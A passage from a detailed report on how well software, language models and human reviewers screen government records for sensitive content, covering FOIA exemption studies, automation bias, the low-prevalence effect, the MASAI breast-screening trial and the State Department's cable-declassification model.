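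Grossman and Cormack also argue that human screening of a machine's results raises precision but lowers recall. The 2017 paper contains a simulation of this effect, using 567,528 documents from an older TREC collection and decisions that human assessors had recorded years earlier. The software passed 94% of the relevant documents to the simulated reviewers, who rejected so many of them that recall fell to 55%, while precision rose from 6% to 81%.

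Some of the loss in the simulation may reflect honest disagreement, because the answer key was another assessor's opinion. The same disagreement could still cause leaks at an agency that lets a single reader overrule the machine.

### Restricted records in a governor's email

The second experiment in Cormack and Grossman's paper comes closer to the work of a public archive. Roger Christman, a senior archivist for the state of Virginia, had sorted 401,960 emails from Governor Tim Kaine's administration, deciding among other things which archival records to restrict. The state then published the open ones in 2014.

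More than two years later, he reviewed a sample of 2,798 emails again without seeing his earlier decisions. He classified 901 of them differently, and two months later he ruled on those 901 a third time, again blind. The sample deliberately included many difficult emails, so the share he classified differently, about a third, does not apply to the whole collection. Of the records he restricted in at least one of the first two reviews, he restricted an estimated 64% in both.

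The researchers then simulated a machine-assisted review. The software ranked the records, learned from Christman's original decisions, and flagged records for a second review when its ranking conflicted with his decision. The researchers treated his final rulings as correct and compared the simulated review with his original full review.

| Finding restricted records | Recall | Precision | Records read |
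|---|---|---|---|
| Christman's full review | 98% | 75% | 146,594 |
| Simulated machine-assisted review | 95% | 80% | 38,048 |

Recall did not differ significantly between the two methods when averaged over this and two other sorting tasks. On this task, however, Christman's full review would have missed about 20 of every 1,000 restricted records, and the assisted method about 50. The assisted method saved more than 108,000 readings and would also have withheld fewer harmless records. Whether that is worth two and a half times as many leaks depends on what the restricted emails contain.

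Christman's 98% is probably not typical of human reviewers. He was an experienced archivist working in a collection he knew well, and was the final judge of his own decisions. In the older TREC collection, assessors averaged 57% recall when scored against a different assessor.

### The exemption for internal deliberations

Exemption 5 of the US Freedom of Information Act covers, among other things, the internal advice and discussion that precede a government decision. A paragraph qualifies if it predates the decision and contains opinion or recommendation rather than fact. Screening for this is hard because the same sentence may be exempt in a draft memo and public in a final report.

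*Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (Baron, Sayed and Oard, 2021) describes a test built from Clinton White House records already open to the public. The records came from the files of two domestic policy officials, Elena Kagan and Cynthia Rice. Baron, a lawyer who specialises in freedom of information, labelled about 2,700 paragraphs as exempt or not. A second specialist lawyer independently labelled 447 of them.

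The two lawyers disagreed on 75 of those 447 paragraphs. Baron marked 166 as exempt and his colleague marked 229. Many of the disagreements concerned talking points for officials' public appearances, and courts have not settled whether the exemption covers those. The lawyers then met and agreed on a final set of labels. Baron changed 60 of his labels and his colleague changed 15.

Those changes make it possible to score the lawyers' original decisions against the final labels, the same way a classifier is scored. Baron had found roughly three-quarters of the exempt paragraphs, and the second lawyer had found nearly all of them. At least 95% of what each had marked was correct. A support vector machine, a standard text classifier, found 87% of the exempt paragraphs, which put it between the two lawyers, but only 80% of what it marked was correct.

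The comparison is not quite even, because the classifier had learned from other paragraphs in the same batch with the same agreed labels, and the lawyers had written the answer key. It still shows that results can depend heavily on which expert does the review. Searching for keywords such as "recommendation", "option" and "candid" did far worse than the classifier or the lawyers, finding only about 30% of the exempt paragraphs.

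Baron and colleagues also simplified the law to make the test manageable. They treated every document as a draft, and they ignored a rule that agencies may withhold a passage only if they can foresee harm from its release. An agency reviewer would have to consider whether each document was a draft and whether harm was foreseeable, often using information that is not in the document.

A later team split records from the same files into sentences and labelled a sentence as exempt only if it would be deliberative in any context. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) tested two language models on 4,502 of these sentences, 1,291 of them exempt. The models were Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough for an agency to run on its own hardware without sending unreleased records to an outside company, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap commercial model.

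The researchers tried eight ways of prompting each model. The simplest prompt asked whether a sentence was deliberative under Exemption 5. The one that worked best for Qwen made it reason in steps, first about whether a decision was still open and then about whether the sentence expressed an opinion. That prompt also included five sentences that Qwen had previously got wrong, with the correct reasoning. For comparison, they quoted earlier results from BERT, an older kind of language model that other researchers had trained on labelled sentences from these records.

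| System | Recall | Precision | Exempt sentences missed | Other sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, with training | 71% | 73% | 374 | 339 |
| Qwen, simple question | 46% | 71% | 700 | 244 |
| Qwen, best prompt | 80% | 54% | 258 | 873 |
| Gemini, simple question | 81% | 55% | 248 | 840 |

The two right-hand columns are calculated from recall and precision. Qwen with its best prompt was almost as good as the commercial model, and rewording the prompt had cut its misses by more than half. But an agency that released every sentence Qwen cleared would still leak one in five of the exempt sentences, and about 10% of the sentences it released would be exempt.

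Larooij and Graus also tested using a second copy of a model to check the first, with a third to settle disagreements. With Qwen, this lowered recall, to 40% in one version. They examined 1,538 cases in which the third copy sided with the second against the first. These reversals were wrong more often than right. They removed 611 false alarms and recovered 129 missed sentences, but they also cleared 476 sentences that the first copy had correctly flagged and created 322 new false alarms.

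Nobody measured how well a second human reviewer would do on the same sentences, so an 80% recall might be worse than a careful specialist's or better than a hurried one's. The records and labels are also public, and either model's training data could have included them. Because Larooij and Graus chose one model for its size and the other for its price, the scores are weak evidence of what the strongest current models could do.

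Results may be quite different for other kinds of sensitive content. When a hospital removes names and dates from medical notes, those items usually identify a patient whatever the rest of the sentence means. Experts will probably agree about them more often than about whether a memo is deliberative, which makes errors easier to count. The hospital would still need to test its own software and staff on the same notes, since a recall of 80% on policy memos is almost no evidence of recall on patients' names.

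### When the answer key is wrong

If an agency has no better standard than its reviewers' past decisions, it can report how often its model agrees with them, as the State Department does for its cables. This agreement rate reflects errors by both the model and the reviewers, and a high rate may mean only that the model has learned to repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

Suppose a reviewer clears an email that mentions "our friend at the harbour office", but the model flags it because another file shows that the phrase refers to an informant. The model is right, but the test counts its flag as a false alarm because the reviewer cleared the email.

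Now suppose that 50 of 1,000 documents are sensitive. The reviewer marked 40 of them, missed ten, and also marked ten harmless documents by mistake. Four different machines would then get these results:

| What the machine does | Agreement with the reviewer | Recall according to the reviewer's key | Documents it really leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 95% | 0% | 50 |
| Flags only 20 of the reviewer's 50 | 97% | 40% | At least 30 |
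| Is right about every document | 98% | 80% | 0 |
| Copies the reviewer exactly | 100% | 100% | 10 |

The perfect machine scores lower than the one that copies the reviewer, and only one point higher than a machine that leaks at least 30 documents. When sensitive documents are rare, an agreement rate of 97% is therefore weak evidence that a machine catches them.

The kind of mistake in the answer key also affects the score. Cormack and Grossman point out that no machine can reproduce a reviewer's random slips, so these lower the score of even an excellent system. A machine can learn systematic mistakes, however, and its score rises when it repeats them. If a reviewer always clears talking points, a model trained on that reviewer's decisions may clear them too, and a test against the same reviewer's decisions will not count this as an error.

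A small error rate in the key can greatly distort a score when the collection is large. Suppose 2,500 of the 836,165 Enron documents are relevant, and reviewers find all of them but also wrongly mark 1% of the others as relevant. Their key then lists about 10,800 documents as relevant, and a perfect machine appears to have a recall of 23%. Something similar happened at TREC in 2009, when the best entries on four requests had an estimated recall below 20% in the draft results and about 80% in the final results, after senior lawyers had corrected the labels.

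Researchers disagree about why reviewers' labels conflict. Grossman and Cormack attribute most of the inconsistency to human error, while others consider relevance inherently fuzzy, according to e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012), a post on a practitioner's blog. Clearer instructions do not seem to help much. In *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement* (Webber, Toth and Desamito, 2012), two people labeled documents, using a general description of the topic for some and detailed guidelines for others. The guidelines did not significantly improve agreement, either between the two people or with the official labels.

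Both explanations probably apply to sensitivity screening. A second look would have corrected the mistake on the shredding email. But the two lawyers in the Exemption 5 study disagreed about talking points because the law was unclear, and more care would not have settled that. A test that reports results separately for documents with a clear answer and documents where the law is unsettled would show whether a model is making mistakes or applying one reading of an open legal question.

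The usual remedy is to have another expert rule on every document that the machine and the original reviewer classified differently, without knowing which classification was the machine's. In the example of 1,000 documents, the expert would need to make only 20 rulings to discover that the third machine was perfect. These rulings would not reveal sensitive documents that both the machine and the reviewer had cleared. To find those, the expert must also read a random sample of the documents that both classified the same way.

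Statisticians can also estimate error rates without an answer key by comparing several independent sets of labels, a method called latent class analysis. It assumes that, among documents with the same true status, one reviewer's errors are unrelated to another's. This is doubtful in screening, where reviewers often make the same mistakes.

### New topics, deadlines and people in the loop

A model can perform much worse on files unlike those it was trained on. When Baron and colleagues trained and tested the support vector machine on Kagan's files, its recall was 72% and its precision was 67%. When they trained it instead on Rice's files, labelled by the same lawyer, its recall on Kagan's files fell to 64% and its precision to 42%. On a score that combines the two measures, it was then hardly better than flagging every paragraph.

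Even that small advantage came from easy material. Many of the paragraphs were email headers and signature blocks, which agencies almost never withhold under this exemption. In the reported examples that exclude these, no classifier tested on an unfamiliar official or reviewer did better than flagging every paragraph. One classifier also did poorly on drug policy, the largest topic in the collection, after training on all the other topics. Its combined score was about half what flagging every paragraph would have earned.

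Language models may perform better because they do not need to be trained on labelled records. On the batch that earlier researchers had found hardest, Larooij and Graus measured a recall of 75% for Qwen with its best prompt, compared with 42% to 60% for the older trained classifiers. But every sentence in the test came from two officials who worked in the same White House office in the 1990s. An agency with police files or recent diplomatic cables would have to test the model on those.

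None of these studies varied the time reviewers had for each document, so they cannot show how much accuracy people lose as a release date approaches. The Waterloo team averaged 22 seconds per document in one phase and three seconds in another, but the phases involved different documents and tasks.

The share of relevant documents in a set may also affect how well reviewers find them. The manual reviewers at TREC read samples that contained a higher share of relevant documents than the full collection. Grossman and Cormack suspect that boredom and fatigue would have made these reviewers miss more in the full collection. But other research they cite suggests that people who see many relevant documents become less willing to mark any one as relevant, so the richer samples may have lowered recall.

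In the tests that scored human reviewers, the reviewers generally did not see a machine's recommendations. Christman made his original decisions about the Virginia emails years before the simulation, and the researchers replayed them, so the software's recommendations could not change them. A reviewer who sees a recommendation first may correct a mistake because of it or adopt one of the software's mistakes.

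## Experiments on people who check a machine's decisions

People who check a machine's work often see its answer before they read the document. *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) tested how this affects the screening of government records. Eight people each read 60 British government documents and decided whether they contained sensitive personal information or material that could damage international relations. All eight had a background in politics or international relations and received an hour of training, but none was a professional reviewer.

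The documents came in three batches of 20, each with five sensitive ones. For one batch, the screen showed no prediction. For another, it showed simulated predictions with the accuracy of a typical classifier at the time. These correctly flagged three of the five sensitive documents and wrongly flagged three harmless ones. For the remaining batch, every prediction matched the judgement of an expert reviewer from a government department. The participants knew that the predictions could be wrong but not how often.

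| Predictions shown | Sensitive documents caught, of 40 | Harmless documents wrongly marked, of 120 | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 38 | 151 |
| Typical accuracy | 23 | 24 | 260 |
| All correct | 34 | 27 | 244 |

Without predictions, the reviewers marked about a third of the sensitive documents and about a third of the harmless ones, so they did no better than chance. One of them found none of the five sensitive documents.

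The typical predictions helped the reviewers a great deal, but only brought them up to the classifier's level. On its own, the simulated classifier would have missed 16 of the 40 sensitive documents and wrongly flagged 24 harmless ones. The reviewers who read every document with its help missed 17 and wrongly marked 24, so full review did not reduce the number of leaks. It is unclear from these totals whether the reviewers mostly followed the classifier, or caught some of its misses and overruled about as many of its correct flags.

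Even when every prediction was correct, the reviewers let through six sensitive documents and marked 27 harmless ones as sensitive. Some of these decisions may be reasonable disagreements, because a single expert had labelled each document and experts agree only moderately about sensitivity.

Reviewers read about 95 words a minute faster when they agreed with the prediction. The software prompted them to highlight the sensitive text in any document they marked as sensitive, but clearing a document required only a short comment. Accepting a wrong clearance therefore took less work than correcting it.

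McDonald and colleagues suggest that governments could recruit less experienced reviewers, give them predictions, and keep the experts for the riskiest documents. The gain in speed supports this, but with typical predictions 17 of the 40 sensitive documents would still have been released. The experiment was small, and each condition had its own 20 documents, so the batch without predictions may have been harder. The researchers did not test a poor classifier, which might have made better reviewers perform worse.

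Software can also help reviewers by grouping related documents. Narvala, McDonald and Ounis (2022) studied this approach in *The Role of Latent Semantic Categories and Clustering in Enhancing the Efficiency*, and Narvala (2024) gives a fuller account in *Identifying Latent Relationship Information in Documents for Efficient and Effective Sensitivity Review*. Forty-two crowd workers looked for personal information in short passages from government documents. They worked faster when software had grouped the passages by topic, such as crime or politics, and were about as accurate. In another of Narvala's experiments, reviewers who read related documents together as threads, each following one event or discussion, were faster and more accurate than those who read them one by one. Reviewers reading a thread may see that a harmless-looking detail in one document identifies someone named in another.

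The grouping experiment probably overstates the workers' accuracy, because the researchers dropped eight of the original 50 workers for poor results or for misunderstanding the task. Narvala also found that reviewers could release more documents in a fixed time by starting with the groups that a classifier rated as least sensitive. But that order gives reviewers long runs of documents with almost nothing to find, and people search less well in such runs.

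### Rare errors are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. Their volunteers missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this as a four-fold increase in the miss rate.

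One explanation is that people stop searching sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes a "quitting threshold", the point at which a person gives up and reports that nothing is there. When targets are rare, people reach that point after inspecting less of each image. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they also become less willing to call something a target. A document reviewer with the same habits would read less of each document and clear more of the doubtful passages.

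Training does not stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. The service missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases had cancer, and they missed 12%. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note in their review of earlier research that airport security officers show the same effect.

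In at least one experiment, reported in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, low prevalence did not increase misses, even among novices. The paper suggests that the task may have been too easy, since people made few errors overall. If difficulty does matter, a reviewer might still spot bank account numbers when they are rare, but miss more of the indirect clues to an informant's identity when those are rare.

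A better machine makes the checker's job harder, because it leaves fewer errors to find. In the example of a million documents, about one in 950 documents the machine clears is sensitive. If the machine's recall rose from 95% to 99%, that would fall to about one in 4,750. Someone reading a document a minute would then come across a sensitive one roughly every 79 hours, or two working weeks. Sensitive documents would be rarer than any target in Wolfe's experiment and much rarer than cancer in breast screening, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts at three or four cases per 1,000 women.

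The better machine would still reduce leaks overall. If the reader's catch rate fell from 80% to 60% because errors had become so rare, leaks would drop from 200 to 80. But the reader would prevent only 120 leaks instead of 800, in almost the same number of hours. Without a reader, the better machine would leak 200 documents, as many as the weaker machine with a reader who catches 80% of its errors.

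The size of the drop in this example is a guess. The experiments on prevalence used images, which a person can stop examining after a glance, while a reviewer may read a whole page. The document experiment by McDonald and colleagues could not have shown the effect because a quarter of the documents in every batch were sensitive.

### Accepting the machine's mistakes

In most of the prevalence experiments, people searched without a machine's advice. A machine that wrongly clears a document adds a problem, because its advice is that there is nothing to find. Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, measured how such advice affects people who screen documents for a living.

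The three researchers work at Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US nuclear weapons programme. They tested 14 derivative classifiers, technical specialists who compare documents with an official guide to decide what is classified. Each read 24 paragraph-length excerpts about a weapon system, 16 of them classified. The screen showed a correct suggestion for half the excerpts, a wrong one for a quarter and none for the rest.

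The specialists were more accurate with correct suggestions than with none, and less accurate with wrong ones. The clearest drop came when a machine-learning model labelled a classified excerpt "unclassified" and displayed its score and a list of key terms. The specialists' accuracy on classified excerpts was 25% lower in these cases than without a suggestion. The researchers did not publish the underlying rates for security reasons, but if the specialists normally caught 80% of classified excerpts, they would have caught 60% after this kind of mistake.

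The researchers had created the wrong suggestions by changing the verdict but leaving the highlighted terms as they were, so the specialists were more likely to miss the classified content even with the relevant words highlighted. A different model, built from the rules in the classification guide, showed no terms or rules when it wrongly cleared an excerpt, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy. Stites and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when it comes with more information.

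This experiment does not provide enough support for that conclusion. The two models differed in other ways, and if the wrong suggestions were split evenly between them, each specialist saw only about two classified excerpts that the machine-learning model had wrongly cleared.

A follow-up experiment used whole documents of up to 113 pages and gave seven specialists an interactive copy of the classification guide. Correct suggestions doubled their accuracy on classified documents and cut the time by 42%. Wrong suggestions had no clear effect, but with only seven specialists, the true effect could have been large in either direction. The specialists felt more confident when they accepted a wrong "unclassified" suggestion than when they rejected one. An agency that rechecked only the documents its reviewers felt unsure about could therefore miss these errors.

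Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect among radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least and most experienced groups both graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced group graded only about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

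Neither document experiment used a large language model, which can write a fluent explanation of why a document is safe to release. If Stites and colleagues are right about explanations, such explanations could make the model's misses harder to catch than those of older software. An agency could test this by showing reviewers the same wrongly cleared documents with and without the explanation.

### Time pressure, workload and fatigue

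Agencies often budget much less time per document than people took in these experiments. At the speeds McDonald and colleagues measured, a 500-word document would take about 3.3 minutes unaided and about 1.9 minutes with typical predictions. The earlier estimate of 15,875 hours to read the 952,500 cleared documents allowed one minute each. If each document were 500 words long, reading them all at the assisted speed would take about 30,500 hours. A reviewer allowed only thirty seconds per document would have to work at almost four times the assisted speed.

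Those speeds include the time reviewers spent highlighting passages and writing comments, so reading alone may be faster. The reviewers also worked in favourable conditions, with 15 to 19 hours of training and reviewing spread over two weeks and breaks whenever they liked. None of the document experiments imposed a deadline like the one that rushed the review of the Epstein files, so they cannot show how many more documents people miss when they have half as much time.

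Extra time alone may not help much either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues forced people to respond more slowly, and this did not improve their detection of rare targets. A reviewer who expects to find nothing may wait during the extra seconds instead of searching. Hurrying can still do harm, since a reviewer who has no time to open an attachment cannot find what is in it.

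The best evidence on fatigue comes from English breast screening, where two people normally read each batch of mammograms in the same order. If both get tired, they will be at their worst on the same images. In a 2016 trial by Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, the second reader went through the batch in reverse order for half of about 1.2 million women. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with the reversed order and 0.87% with the usual one, not a significant difference. Detection did not fall as readers worked through a batch. Batches of mammograms are usually much shorter than a full day of reading files, so document reviewers may still tire in ways this trial did not detect.

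### When a person and a machine work together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. People and AI together did about 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better on its own.

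The losses came from decision tasks, while tasks where people and machines created something together tended to show gains. The combination tended to do better than either people or the machine alone when people were more accurate, and worse than the machine alone when the machine was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging whether to trust the machine or themselves.

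The document experiments mostly fit this pattern. The reviewers in the Glasgow experiment matched the typical classifier but did worse than the perfect one. *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI* describes a case where the software did far worse than a human reviewer. One team had to find 32 relevant studies among 2,172 abstracts, about 1.5%. The software alone missed 31 of them, while a single human reviewer missed seven. Reviewer and software together also missed seven, so the software neither helped nor harmed recall.

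These averages include arrangements where people could overrule the machine in either direction. When the concern is leaks, an agency can avoid part of the loss by limiting what checkers may do. If checkers can flag documents that the machine cleared but cannot remove the machine's flags, the combination will never leak more than the machine alone. However, every harmless document the machine flagged stays withheld. An agency could withhold fewer of these by allowing the release of a flagged document when two people agree to it.

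### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, tested how well a machine could direct human attention in real work. Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, software scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

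The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers. It then followed them for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. *The Lancet* published the results in January 2026.

| | With AI | Usual two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
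| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a better measure of misses, because the extra cancers found at screening can include slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. There were slightly fewer interval cancers with AI. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, but an increase of more than about 18% is unlikely.

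This is much stronger evidence than the small document experiments provide. It shows that in one kind of screening, people can drop about 85% of second readings with no sign that they miss more, provided the machine is good at deciding which cases need a second reader. Dropping them nearly halves the total number of readings. An agency could do the same by having one person read every document and a second person read those the machine scores highest.

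In MASAI, a radiologist looked at every image, including those with the lowest scores, so the results do not support letting a machine clear documents that nobody opens. Some of the benefit may also have come from the software's marks on the images, and similar marks would not help a document reviewer if the software missed the clues in the text.

Missed cancers also tend to be found later, because an overlooked tumour usually grows until a doctor diagnoses it. This let the researchers count 82 and 93 interval cancers. A leaked document may harm an informant without the agency ever learning why, so an agency that copied the trial would have to count its misses by having experts reread a sample of released documents.

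Cancer is also a more stable target than sensitive content, which depends on context and changes over time. A machine that has ranked mammograms well for two years may need far fewer new tests than one that screens a new set of records every month.

### Ways to make checking more effective

Airports have long used planted test items. Threat Image Projection software inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag and notifies the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training. Becker and colleagues tested whether planted items also improve the search for real ones.

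In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and 10% of the 250 ordinary images contained one. Adding 50 images that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, increased the share of Ts that the students found in the ordinary images. False alarms stayed at about 2% or less. Scattering the added images through the task worked about as well as showing a mixed set in one block halfway through.

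The benefit mostly applied to targets that resembled the planted ones. When students searched for both T and O, planting more of one letter helped them mainly with that letter. Eye tracking in another experiment suggested that the planted items drew the students' eyes towards similar shapes without making them inspect more of the image. The improvement seemed to come from targets appearing more common rather than from the feedback.

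An agency could plant documents that people have already confirmed as sensitive. In the million-document example, it would need about 18,400 of them to raise the share of sensitive documents in the cleared pile from 0.1% to 2%. Reading them at one minute each would add little more than 300 hours to the 15,875 hours for the pile itself. Planting one for every five ordinary documents, the ratio Becker and colleagues used, would take about 190,500 documents and add 3,175 hours.

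The machine's 19,000 correct flags would supply enough documents for the smaller plan, but these documents are sensitive in ways the machine can recognise, and the reviewers are looking for what it missed. If planted documents work like planted letters, using these could train reviewers to find more of what the machine already finds. Sensitive documents that the machine missed and earlier sample checks caught would be better, perhaps with the names and dates changed so that an agency can use each one several times. The agency must also mark every planted document securely, so that any that reviewers miss are not released.

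Evidence from other settings is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve detection over having two people screen everything. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets improved detection in an earlier baggage experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, but also increased false alarms. For an agency, more false alarms would mean withholding more harmless material. Planting known sensitive documents is still worthwhile as a way to measure whether reviewers have stopped catching them.

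Many other remedies have done little to help people find rare targets. It didn't help to show people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, or to show each image in two halves. Studies have had mixed results on whether a second searcher reduces the effect. Filming people improved their detection overall but didn't narrow the gap between rare and common targets. That could still be useful to an agency, which cares more about the total number of leaks than about the gap. Rewards may help a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although prevalence had a stronger influence than reward.

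In one experiment that Becker and colleagues describe, the effect disappeared when people had to choose the item that looked most like the target, even if no target was present. But it came back when other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target. An agency could ask its reviewers to mark the most sensitive passage in every document, which would at least make them look for one. But their expectation that almost nothing is sensitive might still impair their final decision on whether to withhold it.

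The evidence for shorter shifts is weaker than their popularity suggests. The English trial found no decline in readers' performance within a batch of mammograms, so there was no decline for a break to prevent. An agency can cheaply check whether its own reviewers get worse during a shift by comparing how many planted documents they catch in the first and last hours.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer would protect their judgement from its mistakes. Neither document experiment tested this, since both displayed the prediction from the start, but the Glasgow experiment's figures can be used to estimate what it might achieve. Unaided reviewers caught 32.5% of the sensitive documents, and the typical classifier caught 60%. If their errors were independent and the agency withheld every document that either had flagged, it would catch about 73% of the sensitive documents.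 It would also withhold about 45% of the harmless ones and lose the time saved by showing reviewers the predictions. With more skilled reviewers, the balance between sensitive documents caught and harmless ones withheld would be better, and the agency could save time by using this method only for a random share of documents.

Another proposal is to show reviewers the evidence for a decision instead of a verdict. The Sandia experiments suggest that this could speed up the review of long documents, where highlighted terms and links to the classification guide may direct the specialist to the right pages. They also suggest that highlighting the relevant words is not enough when "unclassified" appears beside them, which is a reason to test a version without the verdict. Even without the verdict, highlighting would help mainly with passages the machine had detected. If the machine cleared a document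 because it did not recognise a nickname, it would have no evidence to highlight, and the lack of highlighting may persuade the reviewer that the page is safe.

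## Agencies and courts that already release machine-screened records

Since 2023 the US State Department has used a model to help decide which old diplomatic cables the public may read. Cables are the formal messages that embassies and consulates exchange with Washington. A presidential order automatically declassifies records of lasting historical value after 25 years unless a review finds a reason to exempt them, so each year the department has to review another year's cables.

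Jeffery Charlston, who heads the division that does this work, wrote in an article for the American Historical Association (2023) that his reviewers were handling more than 100,000 cables a year and would face over 650,000 a year by 2030. They could process about a terabyte of records annually. The Clinton presidential library holds roughly four terabytes of digital records, many of which the department must review, and the Obama library holds 250 terabytes in all.

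Before the department used the model, a person opened each cable and clicked a button to declassify it or keep it secret. Eric Stein, the official who proposed the programme, said the department usually declassified 98% to 99% of what it reviewed, and he questioned why it put so much work into records it nearly always released (transcript, Office of Government Information Services, *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2023).

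Cables were a good place to start because they have a standard format, they were created digitally and so needed no scanning, and reviewers had already made decisions on several years of them.

### Training the model and testing it on the cables of 1997

Five data scientists trained the model on decisions that reviewers made in 2020 and 2021 about cables from 1995 and 1996. They treated those decisions as perfect, which Stein acknowledged was a risk. The first versions were only 50% to 60% accurate. Some of the strange results came from badly structured data rather than the content of the cables.

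The model gives each cable a score from 0 to 1, and a low score means the cable resembles those that reviewers declassified. In the State Department's diagrams, the model clears a cable that scores below 0.10 and exempts one that scores above 0.90, and a person reads everything in between. But the results tables in the department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023) give the lower threshold as 0.01. A cable that scored 0.05 would go to a reviewer under that threshold, but the model would clear it under the one in the diagrams.

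The data scientists tested the model on 78,023 cables from 1997 that people had already reviewed.

| Cables from 1997 | Cleared by the model | Exempted by the model | Model unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 48,707 | 883 | 28,433 |
| Reviewers had decided the same | 48,361 | 719 | |
| Reviewers had decided the opposite | 346 | 164 | |

The department put the model's accuracy at 98.97% and compared it with the 96.53% that declassifying everything would achieve. This comparison overstates the model's advantage because the first figure covers only the 49,590 cables that the model decided, while the second appears to cover the whole test set, including the difficult cables that the model left to people. If the department had declassified all 49,590 of those cables, it would have matched the reviewers 97.85% of the time, about one percentage point less than the model did.

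The published counts also allow a rough estimate of recall. If 3.47% of the test cables were exempt, as the 96.53% figure implies, about 2,700 were exempt. The model exempted 719 of these, left about 1,640 for people to decide, and cleared 346. Even if people had caught all 1,640, about one exempt cable in eight would have been released. Some of the 346 may have been harmless cables that a reviewer had wrongly exempted, in which case the model did better than this estimate.

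### Two rounds of checks on the cables of 1998

The department first used the model in an actual review on the 121,536 cables from 1998. In about 20 minutes of computing time, it cleared 72,891, exempted 1,427 and marked 47,218 as uncertain. People then read all the exempted and uncertain cables and a random sample of the cleared ones.

No cable stayed secret on the model's decision alone, which gives strong protection against withholding too much. But most of the cables that the department declassified had no human reader in that year's review, so protection against leaks depends on how well the model avoids clearing sensitive cables and on whether the sample would reveal a problem.

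In *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024) describe two rounds of checks, with the model retrained in between. They planned to sample about 2.5% of the model's predictions. The "expected" figures in this table come from the model's performance in testing.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cables the model cleared | 60% | 91% |
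| Share the model exempted | 1% | 1% |
| Share the model was unsure about | 39% | 8% |
| Cleared cables that people checked | 1,587 | 2,037 |
| Agreement on cleared cables (expected) | 99.9% (99.3%) | 99.5% (99.0%) |
| Exempted cables that people checked | 1,427 | 405 |
| Agreement on exempted cables (expected) | 86.9% (81.4%) | 58.1% (85.0%) |

The department was right to draw a second sample after retraining the model. People ultimately decided about 20% of the cables, declassifying 18% of the total and exempting 2%. The department declassified the other 80% based on the model's prediction. The retrained model had cleared 91%, but people had presumably already read some of those cables because the first model was unsure about them.

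In the second round, reviewers agreed with only 58.1% of the model's exemptions, which means they wanted to declassify about 170 of the 405 cables it had exempted. Stehle and colleagues found that the reviewers had misinterpreted the declassification guidance, and the problem went away after the department went over the policy with them. If the misreading explains most of those decisions, reviewers were about to release cables that they should have withheld under the guidance, and the department noticed only because their decisions differed from the model's.

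The same misreading casts some doubt on the 99.5% agreement rate for cleared cables. A reviewer who is too willing to release will also agree when the model wrongly clears something. Unless reviewers repeated that check after the department had corrected them, the true error rate could be higher than the rate measured in the sample.

### What 99.5% agreement implies

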